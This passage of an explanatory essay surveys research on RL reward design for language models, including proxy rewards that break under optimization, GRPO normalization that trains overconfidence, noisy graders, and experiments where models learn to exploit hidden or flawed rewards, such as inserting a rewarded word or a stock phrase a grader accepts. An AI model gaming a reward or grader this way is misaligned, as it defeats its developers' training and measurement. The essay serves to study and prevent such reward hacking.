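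Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Under normal driving, higher average speed is correlated with shorter commutes. When they trained the cars to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down, and commutes ended up longer than under the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in a language model trained on a learned reward.

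The bonus for opening logs in the four-cause task could fail the same way. If the untrained model tends to make better diagnoses when it opens more logs, the bonus correlates with good work at first. That correlation breaks if training produces a model that opens logs and ignores their contents. Testing on archetypes can't show how far training will change the model's behavior.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose limiting that distance. They prove that if training maximizes the proxy minus a suitable penalty for departing from the base policy, the true reward has a guaranteed lower bound. A stronger correlation allows a smaller penalty. Language-model training often includes a KL penalty, which compares the probabilities that the trained and base policies give to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. In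 their experiments, this kept more of the true reward than the KL penalty did.

### The right order with a weak signal

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a reward's accuracy and its variance. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the reward ranks correctly, which is roughly what a dry run checks. Variance measures how much the scores differ among the answers the current model is likely to give to the same prompt. A reward that gives 0.500 to the model's worst answer and 0.501 to its best can have perfect accuracy but provide very little signal for training.

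Low reward variance provably slows training, however accurate the reward function is. The minimum time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so if the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, the minimum time becomes ten times as long.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and used a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models on its judgments. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which kept the answers in the same order but moved their scores closer together.

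| Reward used in training | Variance on the model's own answers | Pairs of those answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Five weaker reward models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the weaker models did better than training on the true reward. This lead was temporary, since with longer training on a weaker model the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Accuracy therefore still matters, especially in long runs.

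In another experiment, they trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to the next. A dry run can't detect this because it uses the same agents whichever model the team plans to train. Under the rescaled Brier score, the archetypes' rewards range from −1.67 to 1. But if an untrained model never gives the true cause less than 0.2 or more than 0.3, and spreads the rest evenly, its rewards range only from −0.14 to 0.13. To measure the reward variance that affects training, the designer has to score the model's own attempts, much as the GeoGuessr team did with its replay.

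### What group-relative training does to the scores

In group-relative training, the effect of the uniform hedger's score of 0 depends on the other attempts in the group, even though the score looks neutral in a dry run. The table shows the hedger's advantage in groups of eight under the rescaled Brier score, where a fully confident answer scores 1 if right and −1.67 if wrong. The last column includes the division by the standard deviation that GRPO normally uses.

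| Group | Average reward | Hedger's advantage | After the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hedgers, 4 wrong answers | −0.83 | +0.83 | +1 |
| 8 hedgers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 hedgers, 1 right answer | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.38 |
| 4 hedgers, 4 right answers | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

A model that starts out confidently wrong will therefore learn to hedge, which is an improvement. But once it hedges in every attempt, all the advantages are zero and training no longer pushes it to read the logs. A single right answer can restart learning, because in a group with seven hedgers it gets an advantage of +2.65 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Whether the model stays stuck depends on how often it still tries to answer, and the archetypes' scores don't measure that.

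The division can even reverse a ranking that the dry run confirmed. Suppose all eight attempts at a fault rely on the same hint, which is right 60% of the time. Seven attempts report the honest probability of 0.6 for the hinted cause, and one reports an exaggerated 0.97.

| | Hint right (60%) | Hint wrong (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agent's reward | 0.72 | −0.53 | 0.22 |
| Exaggerator's reward | 1.00 | −1.56 | −0.03 |
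| Exaggerator's advantage, no division | +0.25 | −0.90 | −0.21 |
| Exaggerator's advantage, with division | +2.65 | −2.65 | +0.53 |

The exaggerator gains a little when the hint is right and loses a lot when it is wrong, so its average reward is lower. After the division, the gain and the loss are the same size, so only their frequency matters, and the exaggerator gains 60% of the time. The dry run would show the honest agent scoring 0.24 higher on average, but training would encourage the exaggerator. This is the same effect that He and colleagues found with penalties for wrong answers.

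### Proper rewards that trained overconfident models

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this effect in real training runs. Their models had to predict the probability of a binary event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, which is a strictly proper scoring rule.

The simpler experiment used 10,000 generated questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model learned to choose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. In the other experiment, a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell, and the outcomes came from laboratory data. The table shows the calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies, and the accuracy when any probability above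 0.5 counts as a "yes".

| Training algorithm | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. On the simulated questions, ordinary GRPO ended up giving 0.99 to every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 to every category below it.

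Bereket and Leskovec trace the problem to how widely the rewards in a group vary. When most predictions are well above one half, the rewards vary more if the answer is "no". The division then shrinks the penalties for those failures more than the gains from successes. Overconfident predictions become more common, which increases the imbalance and makes the next update push harder in the same direction. They calculated a similar bias for the Brier score but did not train a model with it.

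The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, but PPO and RLOO also worked. A team that watched only accuracy would have missed the problem, because accuracy was almost the same for all four algorithms. The problem was visible in the average reward on held-out gene questions, which began to fall early in the GRPO run.

In another case, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to estimate, at any point in an American football game, the probability that the team with the ball will win. They first scored each forecast against the game's result with the Brier score. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, but training made the forecasts less calibrated.

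A single result is a noisy guide to a probability. Suppose a team in a certain position wins 70% of the time, an honest forecast is 0.7, and an exaggerated one is 0.8. The reward for each forecast is minus its squared error.

| Forecast | Team wins (70%) | Team loses (30%) | Average | Scored against the 70% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 | −0.01 |

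The honest forecast earns a higher reward on average, but only by 0.01, and the exaggerated one earns more in seven games out of ten. A dry run over thousands of games would rank the two correctly, but a training step uses only a few games and often reinforces the exaggerated forecast.

A passed test also doesn't show how the reward will affect a model's reasoning, because scripted agents don't reason. When the model wrote out an argument before its forecast, rewarding the forecast made the argument incoherent.

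Singh and colleagues replaced the single game's result with the share of past games that teams won from a similar position, as in the last column of the table. They also stopped the updates from affecting the reasoning, in one version by having the model forecast directly and in another by letting it reason but training only the forecast. With direct forecasts, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a frontier model with no training on the task. But its Brier score was no better than that of the frontier model or a simple table of past results, so it probably learned little beyond what such a table contains.

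Noisy outcomes don't always ruin calibration. Bereket and Leskovec also scored each prediction against a single outcome, and three of their four algorithms produced well-calibrated models. But they caution that good probabilities don't necessarily mean the model reasons rigorously about uncertainty.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the reward code always knows whether an answer is right. Real graders reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how much of this GRPO can tolerate when the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Their result depends on one number:

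```
J  =  share of right answers accepted  −  share of wrong answers accepted
```

In their model of training, the share p of wrong answers changes at the rate

```
− η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²
```

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, the model drifts without learning. As long as J stays positive, errors slow training down but don't change where it ends.

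J is the rate at which a grader accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, so it doesn't depend on how many of each the model produces. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which makes J 0.6. If the model gets only 5 of 100 attempts right, the grader accepts about 4 or 5 right answers and 28 or 29 wrong ones. Most of the rewarded answers are wrong, but a right answer is still three times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one, so training moves in the right direction.

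Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and deliberately adding errors to the grader's verdicts. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

The errors in that experiment were random, but a model can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers and 95% of answers that consist of a stock phrase. If the phrase makes up 1% of the model's wrong answers, J is about 0.79, which looks excellent, even though the phrase earns the reward more often than a right answer does. J falls as the phrase becomes more common, reaching −0.05 when it makes up all of the model's wrong answers. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates can drift as the model changes.

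This is a reason to calculate J separately for each wrong archetype. A judge should accept each of them less often than it accepts the oracle's answers in their various formats. An average over all the wrong answers can hide the archetype that would receive the most reward in training.

An oracle can also get full marks on a task that the model will never learn. If the model never produces a right answer, p is 1, the formula gives a rate of change of zero, and training can't begin, whichever grader is used.

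### A reward can suit one algorithm and fail another

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked whether a good reward stays good when the training algorithm changes. They used a small grid world with food and water in different corners, where an agent has to eat as often as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did. Then they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.07, so a function's place in one list barely predicted its place in the other. They also compared four algorithms on 107 functions written by practitioners. All 107 encoded the intended behaviour, at least when food and water were close together, but the correlations between algorithms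 ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One function led to an average total of 232,055 well-fed steps with one algorithm and 107 with another. They chose that example because it was extreme, but the difference remained when they repeated the test 30 times.

Practitioners made the same mistake. In a study of 30 practitioners, 22 tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of those 22 had discarded a function that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms.

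These were small agents in one grid world, so the figures don't carry over to language models. But the problem has the same form as the one with GRPO's division. A reward that passed its dry run and trained well may still need a new pilot run when the team changes the algorithm or its settings.

### Do models learn the exploits that designers script?

When a scripted cheat outscores honest work, the designer expects a model to find the same trick. Experiments with small models suggest that scripted tests often predict a model's behavior poorly. A model may never find the trick that worked for the script, or it may find a way to cheat even though every scripted cheat scored below honest work.

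*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes an attempt to make a 0.5-billion-parameter model cheat. In Wordle, the player guesses a secret word and gets a green tile for each letter in the right place and a yellow tile for each letter that belongs elsewhere. The flawed reward functions gave credit for coloured tiles instead of for solving the game quickly.

Each reward first had to pass a gate that works much like a dry run. A competent policy had to earn at least 1.5 times as much as a random one, and the reward had to correlate with quick solutions. The author deliberately made one version worse, so that it gave more reward for yellow tiles than for green ones, and it still passed with a ratio of 1.72. Only a reward that ignored green tiles failed.

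The author ran GRPO seven times with rewards that had passed. From the fourth run on, the author predicted that the model would learn to cheat, and was wrong each time. In the fourth run, the model got better at Wordle instead, solving 68% of its games, up from 57.5%. One reason was that cheating earned only 0.03 to 0.04 more reward than normal play, according to a calculation using the secret words.

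For the sixth run, the author raised this margin to about 1.2 by adding up the tile rewards over all the turns, so that longer games earned more reward. The model's games grew to an average of six turns at the peak, but had fallen back to 3.75 by the end of training. The author then removed the KL penalty, and the model still didn't learn to cheat.

The exploit still existed. The model was trained to imitate a script that collected yellow tiles. One version of the script cheated for the first few turns and then played normally. The model that copied it solved 64.5% of games, up from 53%, but took longer, so its score for quick solutions fell from 0.245 to 0.207. The experiments used one random seed and a tiny model that already played well, so they don't show how often a larger model would pass up such an exploit.

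Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports a result that is surprising in the opposite way. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden reward for using a particular word. The table shows how common each word was before training and how many training steps it took for half of the stories to contain it.

| Word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half had it |
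|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

The word "Tuesday" has no natural place in such a story, and before training it appeared in about one in 640. After 100 training steps, it appeared in 47.7% of the stories, and the share was still rising. A designer who had read 200 of the model's stories before training would have had a 73% chance of never seeing the word.

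The difficulty of the honest task mattered too. In other runs, the model had to follow a set of writing rules, while the hidden reward was for using the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any credit, which it almost never managed, half of its texts contained the word after 38 steps. When it could earn partial credit for seven rules and gradually improve, reaching half took 77 steps. Prime Intellect also tried banning the letter "v", which should have kept the model from writing "silver", but the ban made the honest task harder and the model took up the word more readily.

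The two sets of experiments differ in how much a model loses by cheating. A story can include "Tuesday" and still be a good story, whereas to cheat, the Wordle model had to give up quick wins it already knew how to get. This difference may also explain why Tan and colleagues found that one faulty reward ruined a model on one set of mathematics problems and did almost no harm on another.

A designer should compare a scripted cheat's score with what the untrained model earns now, because training favors behavior that scores higher than what the model already does. *PRobe*, for example, reports a pass for any cheat that earns less than 40% of the oracle's average. If the untrained model earns 20%, a cheat that earns 39% would pass and still nearly double the model's reward.

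### The case for running it anyway

Defenders of the dry run can accept all these limits and reply that the test takes almost no effort and that they never meant it to stand alone. Many faults are also much simpler than the ones in this section. In the study by Booth and colleagues, 16 of the 30 practitioners submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task in at least one layout. One of these functions gave the agent 0.3 points for every step in which it was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever, a fault that a script of a few lines would have exposed.

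A scripted agent that fails its test can also prevent a wasted training run. The Wordle author's first attempt to train a cheating model by imitation didn't work because the script the model copied gave too weak a signal about which words to choose. The author then scored each script before training and required a score of at least 0.44. The next script scored 0.568, and the model that copied it learned to cheat.

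Saving money is a weaker reason for a dry run on scripted agents than it used to be, at least for small models. Prime Intellect's runs took about 30 minutes and cost $0.64, so a team can also afford to train a small model and see what exploits it finds. But a larger model may find different ones, and a failed pilot run is harder to diagnose than a failed dry run.

A team can defend the test as one check among several only if it runs the others. The title of *PRobe*'s chart describes the reward as hard to game, which encourages people to skip those other checks. Skalse and colleagues advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deploying it.
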